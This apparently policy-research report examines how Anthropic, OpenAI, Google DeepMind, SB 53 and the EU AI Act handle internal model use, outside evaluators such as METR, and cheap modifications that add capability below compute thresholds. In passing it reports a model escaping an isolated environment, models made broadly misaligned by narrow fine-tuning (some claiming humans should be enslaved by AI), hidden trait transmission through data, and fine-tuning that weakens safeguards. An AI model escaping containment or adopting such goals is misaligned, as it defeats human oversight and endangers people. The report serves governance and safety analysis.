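Chemical and biological risks don't make an internal model subject to the reporting rules in Anthropic's RSP. This is reasonable for misuse by employees, since there are few of them and the company can monitor what they do. It is less reasonable for theft, because a stolen model would be just as useful to a terrorist whether or not it had ever been on sale. Anthropic relies on its security controls to prevent theft.

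If Anthropic started using an in-scope model internally between two reports, and no report would otherwise review it, the policy also requires the company to explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information.

OpenAI's governance framework covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but only for risks that come from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI doesn't explain which cases. SB 53 lists circumvention as one example of the internal risks a framework must address, so OpenAI's scope looks narrower than the law's. If an employee used Osprey to plan a cyberattack, that would be a risk from internal use even if Osprey never circumvented oversight.

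Under the same framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework sets no deadline for this decision and doesn't require OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework can apply earlier because a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI gives more detail about security. It encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them, and uses controls such as multi-person approval. It also runs models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections by default. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can get out of such an environment, so isolation does not replace assessing what the model might do.

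In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its capability thresholds for machine-learning research. A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. A review before deployment is better timed than a report up to 30 days after a determination, but someone still has to test the model early enough to notice that it has reached the threshold.

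### Assessments and waiting periods in 2026

Outsiders couldn't test Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so METR's access to the private version of the report was particularly valuable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations disagreed about the threshold despite having much of the same evidence, which is a good reason not to make a deadline depend on the company's view alone.

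The public and private versions of the report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up of Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

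The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the call was. Closeness matters here because the RSP's own test for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of progress. (Making research twice as fast isn't quite the same thing, since progress also depends on computing power and on how hard the next improvements are to find.)

In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and announced some voluntary steps (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One is an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains each model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei calls this a small first step.

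Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and some expert probing, but it's only about half the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. The wait also doesn't stop staff from using the model for other work, and the model could misbehave or reveal a security problem while they do. Because the wait starts when training ends, it may not cover checkpoints that staff use while training continues.

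Even so, the two-week wait has an advantage over most rules for internal models because it applies before a risky use begins and has a fixed length. It would be more useful if Anthropic committed to completing a stated set of tests before it ended. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, in which case two weeks per model would make little difference.

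### Embedded evaluators and redactions

METR's six staff at Anthropic work on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow deployment decisions and talk to employees. They could therefore find out that staff were using a model like Osprey long before a report was due. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

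Even when outside evaluators have good access, much of their evidence can stay hidden from the public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

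*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses these ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. METR's findings could still be right, and its disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that it is willing to contradict the company.

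### Confidentiality and disclosure

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This argument is serious when the assessment covers automated research, because the best evidence that a model speeds up research may be a description of the methods that make it work. Publishing those methods could spread the danger being assessed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A company may also write a more candid assessment if it knows that only a regulator will read it.

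The case for disclosure is that outsiders have almost no other way to learn what an internal model can do. They can't benchmark Osprey themselves, as they could a public model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. Outsiders would also bear much of the harm if an internal model escaped or a thief sold it. According to SB 53's findings, public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do.

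Companies have a much stronger case for keeping methods secret than for keeping conclusions secret. A company could publish the date it began using a model extensively, what it uses the model for, which thresholds the model has reached or might have reached, and whether an outside evaluator agrees. Competitors could not learn how to build the model from this information. Publishing it might encourage rivals to race or attract thieves, but Anthropic disclosed Model 2's existence despite those risks.

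California could also extend the Office of Emergency Services' yearly report to cover the internal-use summaries. But readers could probably guess which company an anonymous entry described, because so few companies train models at this scale. The Legislature might do better to require a short public notice under the company's name.

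## How much capability a small modification can add

Compute-based triggers are based on the assumption that a modification using little compute changes a model little. This holds fairly well when the extra compute is used for further ordinary training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models to estimate how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rise with training compute. By this estimate, a model that gets half the questions right would get about 69% right if its developer had used ten times the compute. It would get about 52% right with a third more compute, the amount at which someone who modifies a model usually becomes a provider in the EU.

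But modifiers rarely spend compute that way. They train a model on one kind of task, teach it to copy a stronger model, or add tools without changing the weights. These changes can add far more capability per FLOP, though many do nothing useful or make the model worse.

### The Joint Research Centre study

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned outside experts to study when a modified model should count as a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest judging this by how much the model's behaviour has changed. They describe methods but ran no experiments. They also propose no numerical thresholds, which they consider a policy choice.

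Their first approach is to test both models directly, which can be done in two ways. One is to compare the models' capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four areas defined in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025): attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The assessor adds up the differences between the two profiles, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If Heron's levels are 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the legal fine-tune's are 4, 5, 3 and 2, the distance between them is 2.

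Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to using only the largest single difference, partly because successive changes in the same direction add up. Ten updates that each raise reasoning by 0.1 move the model one point from the original. The sum would account for gradual change as long as the assessor keeps comparing new versions with the original.

The other way is to compare individual answers to multiple-choice questions, using the probability that each model gives to each option. The study recommends a measure called CAPA:

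CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 60%, CAPA is 0.5. Comparing models' profiles and comparing their answers can give opposite results. Two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right may get different ones right, so their profiles match even though their answers differ. Conversely, a modified model may repeat all of the original's answers to easier questions but also solve a harder set that the original couldn't, which changes the profile a lot and the answers only a little.

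Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the law is about general-purpose models, and they accept that a model that improves at only a few specific tasks wouldn't count as new. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find dangerous versions. A fine-tune that is much better at finding software flaws, but no better at anything else, might barely change any of the four levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a profile could also include what a model tends to do, but leave this for future work.

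The second approach predicts the change from proxies that are easier to measure, such as the modification's cost and compute, the amount and variety of data, or the number of parameters changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that one proxy will work for every method, because some methods are more efficient than others and it's much easier to remove an ability than to add one. They recommend testing each popular method separately. For quantisation, a researcher would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how much each model's capability profile changes, and set a threshold only if the number of bits predicts the change. The study doesn't provide this kind of evidence for a one-third threshold or any other.

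A regulator could also classify modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes Hacker and Holweg's version, in which new instructions, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning are insubstantial, while major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking are substantial. A list like this is easy to apply, but some changes to a model's instructions and tools have large effects.

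### Gains measured as extra compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common unit for comparing modifications, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the modification. If compute were an exact guide to capability, a modification that used 0.1% of the original compute would have a gain of 1.001. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

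| Modification | Training compute, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | 0.01% | Unchanged | Over 13 on answering questions |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 0.1% | Unchanged | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | None | 10 times | Over 9 on many tests |
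| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | 0.05% | 200 times | Over 26 on a maths test |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | Unchanged | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Training on human examples and preferences | 0.31% | Unchanged | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests |

These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took them from other papers and many are lower bounds. The gains are also mostly narrow. A model with a calculator may match a much larger one at arithmetic but at nothing else, and the very large figure for following instructions mainly reflects how badly models followed them without that training. Developers now build several of these techniques into their models before release, so someone modifying a released model gains less by adding them again.

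The best later estimate is for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that this training improved results on difficult maths and science tests as much as using around 10 times the training compute would, while probably adding less than 20% to the compute used. Someone could therefore train another company's model this way and stay below the EU's one-third threshold.

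Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's models was 1 to 100, and the estimate depends on guesses about which models share a base. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer, which multiplied the length of its output by 10 to 20. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked.

A firmer cost figure is available for DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its post-training cost $294,000, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) cites a reported $5.6 million for training V3, the model behind it. The modification therefore cost about 5% as much as training the original. It's harder to say how much capability the modification added, because V3 had already learned partly from an earlier version of R1. When models train each other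 like this, there may be no clear baseline for comparison.

### Tools and instructions

A scaffold is a program that organises a model's work without changing its weights, for example by splitting a task into steps and checking each one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had several AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that scored 48.8% without one. Every combination they tested raised the score substantially, and a well-designed scaffold could raise it more than switching to the full GPT-5.4 without one.

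The quality of a scaffold depended mostly on which model wrote it. If that holds generally, a model can become more capable after its last assessment simply because a newer model writes better scaffolds for it.

Fine-tuning and scaffolding can also have a much larger effect together than separately. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports a small experiment on a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using 500 questions that tested factual accuracy:

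| | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.0% | 72.7% |

An assessor who tested the fine-tuned weights alone would have found no gain, and the scaffold's effect on the original model could have been due to chance. This is only one experiment, but it's a good reason to test Heron 1.1's new weights together with its command line.

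*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the training-compute thresholds it reviewed, including the EU's, impose no duties based on the compute a model uses when it runs, though the EU's code of practice does list an increase in this inference compute as a possible reason to update a report. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise do not count adding tools, prompting or scaffolds as modifying the model. That is a reasonable way to define a model, but a regulator that used it to decide what to assess would miss some of the largest capability gains.

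### Strong scores on small budgets

VibeThinker-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, scored 74.4 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* puts its post-training at about 3,900 chip-hours, or $7,800. At the rate in the Commission's example of an H100 running at half speed, that is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. This is roughly a fifth of the default EU threshold for modifying a model without systemic risk when the modifier can't find out how much compute went into it.

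A larger successor came out in June 2026. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has over 200 times as many parameters. In recent programming contests, 123 of its 128 submissions passed. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 70.2, against 82.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 87.6 for Kimi K2.5. Giving it 32 attempts at each question and having it check its own claims raised its score only to 72.9.

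Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can reason well without storing many facts. If they're right, cheap training should improve a model more at tasks where it can check its work, which might include exploiting software flaws, than at tasks that need broad specialist knowledge, as much of biology does. This is speculative, because maths and programming contests don't measure hacking ability.

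The small budgets are also a bit misleading. VibeThinker-3B was trained partly on solutions written by stronger "teacher" models, and its compute total leaves out the compute used to build them. SB 53 doesn't expressly count a teacher model's compute either. Xu and colleagues mostly compare VibeThinker-3B with other finished models, so the scores don't show how much their training added to the base model.

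*DeepSearch* (2025) compares average scores on six maths tests for a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and two models derived from it. The base model averaged 29.1, and a version distilled from DeepSeek R1 averaged 49.5. Another company then used reinforcement learning to raise that version's average to 60.1. This took 16,000 chip-hours, about four times as many as all of VibeThinker-1.5B's post-training.

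The same result can also cost very different amounts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent that cost about $1,700 to train and matched the average score of an earlier one that cost over $30,000. The newer agent cost less because its training data was better. Training it for longer on the same 9,000 examples did not help further and sometimes made it worse, so total compute is a poor guide to the gain in capability, even within one project.

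MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method. Its forecast for the next year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Even if the factor is only 2, a fixed threshold such as SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 operations would let through modifications twice as effective after a year. A threshold set as a fraction of the original compute has the same problem if modifiers need less and less compute for the same gain.

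### Fine-tunes that add little

Most published fine-tunes pose no threat. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested over 2,000 public models from four families. On a mix of tests, a randomly chosen model scored 11 to 18 points below the best official version in its family. The great majority were poor or broken.

A few were much better, though. One fine-tune raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths problems from 83.2% to 96.0%, and another raised Mistral 7B's from 40.6% to 80.7%. Mistral's official version was weak at maths, so it had plenty of room to improve. In the Qwen 7B family, the best fine-tune beat the official model by only 0.8 points overall. Picking the top scorer out of hundreds also exaggerates the gains slightly, because some will have scored well by chance.

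Specialised training can reduce a model's general ability. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that got better at the kind of maths problem it had trained on, while its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell. A model's average score across many tests could therefore fall even though one ability has improved.

These results are a good argument against requiring a full assessment of every fine-tune, but a weaker one for ignoring fine-tunes, because someone looking for a dangerous model needs only one highly capable version, whatever the average. Both that person and a regulator would have trouble finding it, because over 90% of the best models Kahana and colleagues found had no documentation of what they were good at. But the group's search method could pick out a model near the top of its family using an average of 50 questions per model.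 A similar quick screen for dangerous abilities might be practical if someone could write 50 questions that measured those abilities well.

### New abilities and hidden ones

Some apparent gains reflect abilities that the original model already had. Suppose Heron solves a certain hacking task in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. A fine-tuned version that usually succeeds on the first try looks much more capable, but an assessor who gave the original model 16 tries would probably have found that it could do the task.

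*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found this pattern in small models trained to solve puzzles. Fine-tuning on the answers alone improved first attempts at every size, but for the larger models the gain was smaller when they had 16 attempts. Training on worked reasoning as well as answers raised the 16-attempt scores more.

Large-scale reinforcement learning may add new capabilities. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose throughout the training run. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning to solve more problems, not just becoming more reliable at those it could already solve.

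How much this distinction matters for safety depends on whether an attacker can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a computer can make 16 attempts and see which one works, so the original Heron may be nearly as dangerous as the fine-tune. Someone without expertise who asks for help with a biological weapon can't easily tell one correct answer from 15 wrong ones. For that person, a model that is right the first time adds real capability, even if the original could already produce the correct answer in one of 16 attempts.

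### The case for counting compute

The strongest evidence for compute thresholds comes from comparing whole models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to training compute. In their data, the compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold between the first and last periods, far more than the gain from any technique in Davidson's table except those with very narrow benefits.

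Compute is a much poorer guide to an individual model's capability. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from major developers, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after controlling for developer and release date. By their scaling estimate, that gap would raise a score from 50% to about 78% with the same compute.

However, their study can't settle how much capability a small modification can add. It estimates compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens, and it mostly compares models that differ in many ways at once. Its data also stop in March 2025, when reasoning training was still new. Later that year, OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

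Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is an example of a large modification with a large effect. A Cursor executive quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) said about a quarter of the model's compute came from its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%.

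On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public coding test, the measured gain depends on the setup. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it and 73.0% in Moonshot's own results. Raising the total compute to about four times the original therefore added 8.6 points by Cursor's figure for Kimi K2.5, but only 0.7 by Moonshot's. An assessor comparing two versions needs to run both with the same tools and instructions, and ideally with the best available for each.

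Compute also helps identify which base models to worry about. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, among models of the same size, those with more pre-training still performed better after fine-tuning. Modifying Heron with 0.03% of its original compute could therefore produce a much more capable model than doubling the compute of a small model from 2023. Under a threshold based only on the modifier's share of compute, however, the small model would be more likely to require assessment.

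### Changes in behaviour

Compute is least useful for predicting how a model behaves. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some claimed that humans should be enslaved by AI. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the training set had 6,000 examples and that, in one of its own experiments, 27.7% of answers were misaligned.

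If each example were 500 tokens long, one pass through that many examples would take 9 × 10^18 FLOP on a model of Heron's size, less than a ten-millionth of its original training compute. When researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broader bad behaviour largely disappeared. The two training sets contained the same code and would have needed about the same compute, so no compute threshold could have distinguished between them.

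Inspecting training data might not reveal what a model will learn from it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on lists of numbers generated by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Distilling a model may therefore pass on its behaviour as well as its abilities.

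Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which makes its existing abilities available to people whom it would otherwise have refused.

To measure the effect of a modification, an assessor has to test the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that testing only the fine-tuned model mixes up problems the original already had with those the fine-tuning caused. Repeating the training can also give a different result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that a test of one fine-tuned checkpoint doesn't describe the next version made by the same method. For small fine-tunes like those it studied, a full audit took only minutes to hours of compute, so it is practical to test several versions.

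### Direct tests of dangerous capability

Almost all the gains above are on tests of maths, coding or general knowledge. They show that small modifications can have large effects, but not that any of the modified models could help someone carry out an attack, since a model that scores high on maths may or may not be good at hacking.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable modified versions could become in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions modified to maximize these capabilities still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models.

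OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers also concluded that the larger model didn't reach "High" in either area, even when trained with OpenAI's own methods. This is reassuring because few outsiders could have trained it better at the time. The finding is also more useful than a compute figure because it measures how close a modified model can get to the threshold and doesn't depend on who modifies it.

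The result applies only to gpt-oss and to the training methods of 2025. Stronger open-weight models have since come out, such as Kimi K2.5, which scores 87.6 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 80.1 for gpt-oss-120b. A base model that starts closer to a dangerous threshold needs less added capability to cross it, so each new base model needs its own test. A developer would also have to repeat the test as training methods improve. For open weights, repeating the test can only warn people, because the developer can't take back copies that have already been downloaded.

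## Threshold crossings left unassessed or with no responsible party

Small changes can add a lot of capability, so a model may cross a dangerous threshold in a version that nobody has to test. Suppose in each of the following cases that the new version can break into a well-defended company network but the previous one couldn't.

1. Weekly updates: Heron's developer improves the model slightly every week, and the thirtieth update crosses the threshold.
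2. New tools: The developer gives Heron 1.1 a command line and an hour to reason, without changing the weights.
3. Cheap fine-tune: A small security firm downloads Heron's weights, trains them on hacking exercises using 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and sells the result.
4. Chain of modifiers: Three companies modify Heron in turn. Each starts from the previous company's version and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
5. Distilled model: The developer releases Heron Mini, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
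6. Anonymous merge: Someone using a pseudonym averages Heron's weights with those of another open-weight model of the same design, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uploads the result to a public website.

A rule meant to ensure that threshold crossings are assessed can fail in three ways. It may not require an assessment, it may require one but leave it unclear who must carry it out, or it may make someone responsible who doesn't know about the version or can't do anything about it. Extending the rule to more models helps only with the first problem, and doesn't help when nobody can identify the person who uploaded a model.

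### The six cases compared

In the table, "text" means the result follows from the wording of the rule, and "disputed" means the result depends on a reading a court or regulator could reject. The results in the EU column hold if Heron's developer has signed the code of practice, and those in the last two columns hold if it has adopted the framework named.

| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
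|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates | No duty to report if the developer compares each update with the last one (disputed) | Full reassessment within six months (text) | Next Risk Report (text) | Six-monthly review, with no update needed if capabilities haven't materially changed (text) |
| New tools | No duty to report if only new weights make a new version (disputed) | New assessment before release if the change is material (text) | Next Risk Report; sooner only if the developer considers the gain significant (text) | New assessment if the tools materially undermine the earlier one (text) |
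| Cheap fine-tune | No duty to assess (text) | Nobody clearly responsible; original developer doesn't know (disputed) | No duty to assess (text) | No duty to assess (text) |
| Chain of modifiers | No duty to assess unless a modifier has high revenue and earlier companies' compute counts (disputed) | Nobody clearly responsible (disputed) | No duty to assess (text) | No duty to assess (text) |
| Distilled model | No duty to assess (text) | No duty to assess systemic risk if Heron Mini is a separate model (disputed) | Next Risk Report (text) | Probably no duty to assess (disputed) |
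| Anonymous merge | No duty to assess (text) | Nobody clearly responsible; regulator can't find the uploader (disputed) | No duty to assess (text) | No duty to assess (text) |

### When the developer makes the change

Heron's developer is clearly responsible for the weekly updates and the new tools, so the only open questions are whether it must do an assessment and how soon.

In the EU, the six-month rule should eventually catch the update that crossed the threshold. But if that update came out a week after the last full assessment, the developer could release about 24 more versions before the next assessment. The separate duty to reassess after a material change should prevent this, but only if the developer notices that this update, out of thirty similar ones, crossed the threshold.

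SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives some support to the broader reading for the new tools. It excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, so harm that Heron 1.1 causes through a command line can count. But the definition only sets which risks a framework must address, and a developer could still argue that adding a tool doesn't create a new version to report on.

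A customer might add the command line instead. In the EU, Heron's developer would then have to reassess the model if it had reasonable grounds to think the way people use Heron had changed materially. The developer could notice such a change if the customer used Heron through the developer's servers, but probably not if the customer had downloaded the weights.

Some crossings result from how AI systems work together, not from any single version. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first system's provider makes a planned update, which probably isn't a "substantial modification", the alarm system may work less well although nobody has changed it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example closer to dangerous capabilities.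 A developer has a powerful autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two might be together. A company that assessed each model separately could follow every rule in the table and miss that combined risk.

The gap for distilled models in California is partly deliberate. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, and the California Assembly (2025) analysis lists this among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Two provisions of the Act still cover smaller models, but neither requires anyone to test Heron Mini. The first encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models. The second protects whistleblowers who raise concerns about foundation models of any size, so an employee who assesses risks at Heron's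 developer could warn the Attorney General that Heron Mini was dangerous, and the company couldn't lawfully retaliate.

The European Commission could designate Heron Mini as a model with systemic risk even if it is a separate model below the compute threshold. But the provider's extra duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, so someone would have to discover the dangerous ability first.

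### When someone else makes the change

The dispute over whose compute SB 53 counts matters little for small companies that modify models, because on either reading nobody has to assess the security firm's fine-tune. If Heron's original compute counts, the firm becomes a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report, but with revenue below $500 million, it wouldn't have to include a risk assessment. The Act's fines, in the text archived by AGORA, apply only to *large* frontier developers, so the firm wouldn't be fined for skipping the report.

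The dispute matters much more for a high-revenue company, such as Airbnb in Curl's example. On the cumulative reading, such a company would have to write a framework and carry out whatever assessments it promised.

The firm has used far less than a third of Heron's original compute, but the European Commission's guidelines treat that figure as only an indication of a significant change. A new ability to break into well-defended networks ought to count as one. If it does, the firm is the provider of a model with systemic risk, but it would find this out only by running the tests that a provider has to run. The Commission's FAQ mentions only the compute figure, so the firm has a good excuse not to run them.

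If Heron's developer had done the same training itself, the code of practice would have required a new assessment before release. The duty to assess identical weights can therefore depend on who made them. This is strange because the rule is about what models can do, though it makes some sense to place the duty on developers who can afford the testing.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the chain of modifiers. Each company adds less than 20% of Heron's original compute, so none reaches the one-third line alone, but together they add 59%. The significance test might still make one of them a provider. If the third company's version is the first to cross the capability threshold, the main cause may be the first two companies' training. The third company could reasonably say that its change was minor, and the other two could say that their versions were safe.

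The uploader of the anonymous merge meets the EU criterion for becoming a provider if the upload is part of a commercial activity and the second model's training compute (49% of Heron's) counts as part of the modification. If a group made the merge, the Commission would usually treat its coordinator as the provider.

The Act as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are located. In practice, the AI Office can't send questions or a fine to an uploader it knows only by a pseudonym. The Commission treats whoever developed and uploaded the model as the provider, not the website that hosts it.

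### The case for narrow rules

Several of these gaps result from focusing on the most advanced systems, a choice with good arguments in its favor. SB 53's findings state that the law should track those systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The findings also acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation.

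When SB 53 passed, this approach let the state concentrate on very few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that most of the duties apply only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, and that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute one. Caputo (2025) explains that regulating large developers is attractive more broadly because governments could track the resources needed for huge pre-training runs, roughly predict the resulting models' capabilities, and place the burdens on the companies best able to bear them. Caputo also warns that this works less well as progress comes to depend on other methods.

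The argument is good for a small company that trains its own, weaker model, but much less convincing for one that fine-tunes Heron, because that company starts with all of Heron's abilities and so isn't behind the frontier in any way that matters for safety.

If lawmakers leave later risks to later laws, they also need a way to notice those risks. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but discovering that a fine-tuned model can break into company networks doesn't count as one, because an incident requires actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. California might learn about the problem only after an attack, and a new law couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. It seems reasonable to delay costly assessments of derivatives, but that doesn't justify collecting no information about them in the meantime.

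A second argument for narrow rules is that original developers can test for foreseeable modifications before releasing weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. This is the best way to address inexpensive fine-tunes. If Heron's developer trains the model on hacking with its own best methods and the result stays well below the threshold, the security firm's version will very probably stay below it too. The developer can do this without knowing that the firm exists, and the firm doesn't need to run any tests.

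SB 53 leaves this largely to the developer's discretion. Its findings express the hope that frontier developers will take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but they don't impose a duty to do so. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law also doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm. Ordinary negligence law may make them liable in some cases, which gives a careful company another reason to test.

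Such testing is less useful for the other two cases involving outsiders, the chain and the merge. To imitate the chain, Heron's developer would have to use more than half as much compute as it used for Heron. The model used in the merge might not have existed when the developer ran its tests. The Commission partly accepts this point. It makes large modifiers responsible, reasoning that the original provider can't foresee the effects of their changes, but it has no similar rule for several medium-sized modifications in a row.

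The last argument is that most evaluations of fine-tunes would be wasted effort, and the people most likely to misuse a model would ignore the rule. Evaluating 1,000 fine-tunes for four weeks each would occupy about 80 teams for a year, and most public fine-tunes are no better than the original model.

This is a decisive objection to fully assessing every fine-tune, but it doesn't rule out a quick screen, or fuller duties for companies that make large changes. A rule can also be useful without deterring criminals. The security firm has customers and a reputation to protect, may have made a dangerous model by accident, and would probably run an affordable test if the law clearly required one.

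### Proposed repairs

The main proposals each help with some of the six cases, and none of them covers all six.

| Repair | Cases it would help with | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add up compute along a chain | Chain of modifiers | Each company needs reliable figures from the ones before it |
| Count a teacher model's compute | Distilled model | Covers weak students as well as capable ones |
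| Test for changes in behaviour | Weekly updates, new tools; cheap fine-tune if the modifier runs the test | Companies may prefer not to find a problem |
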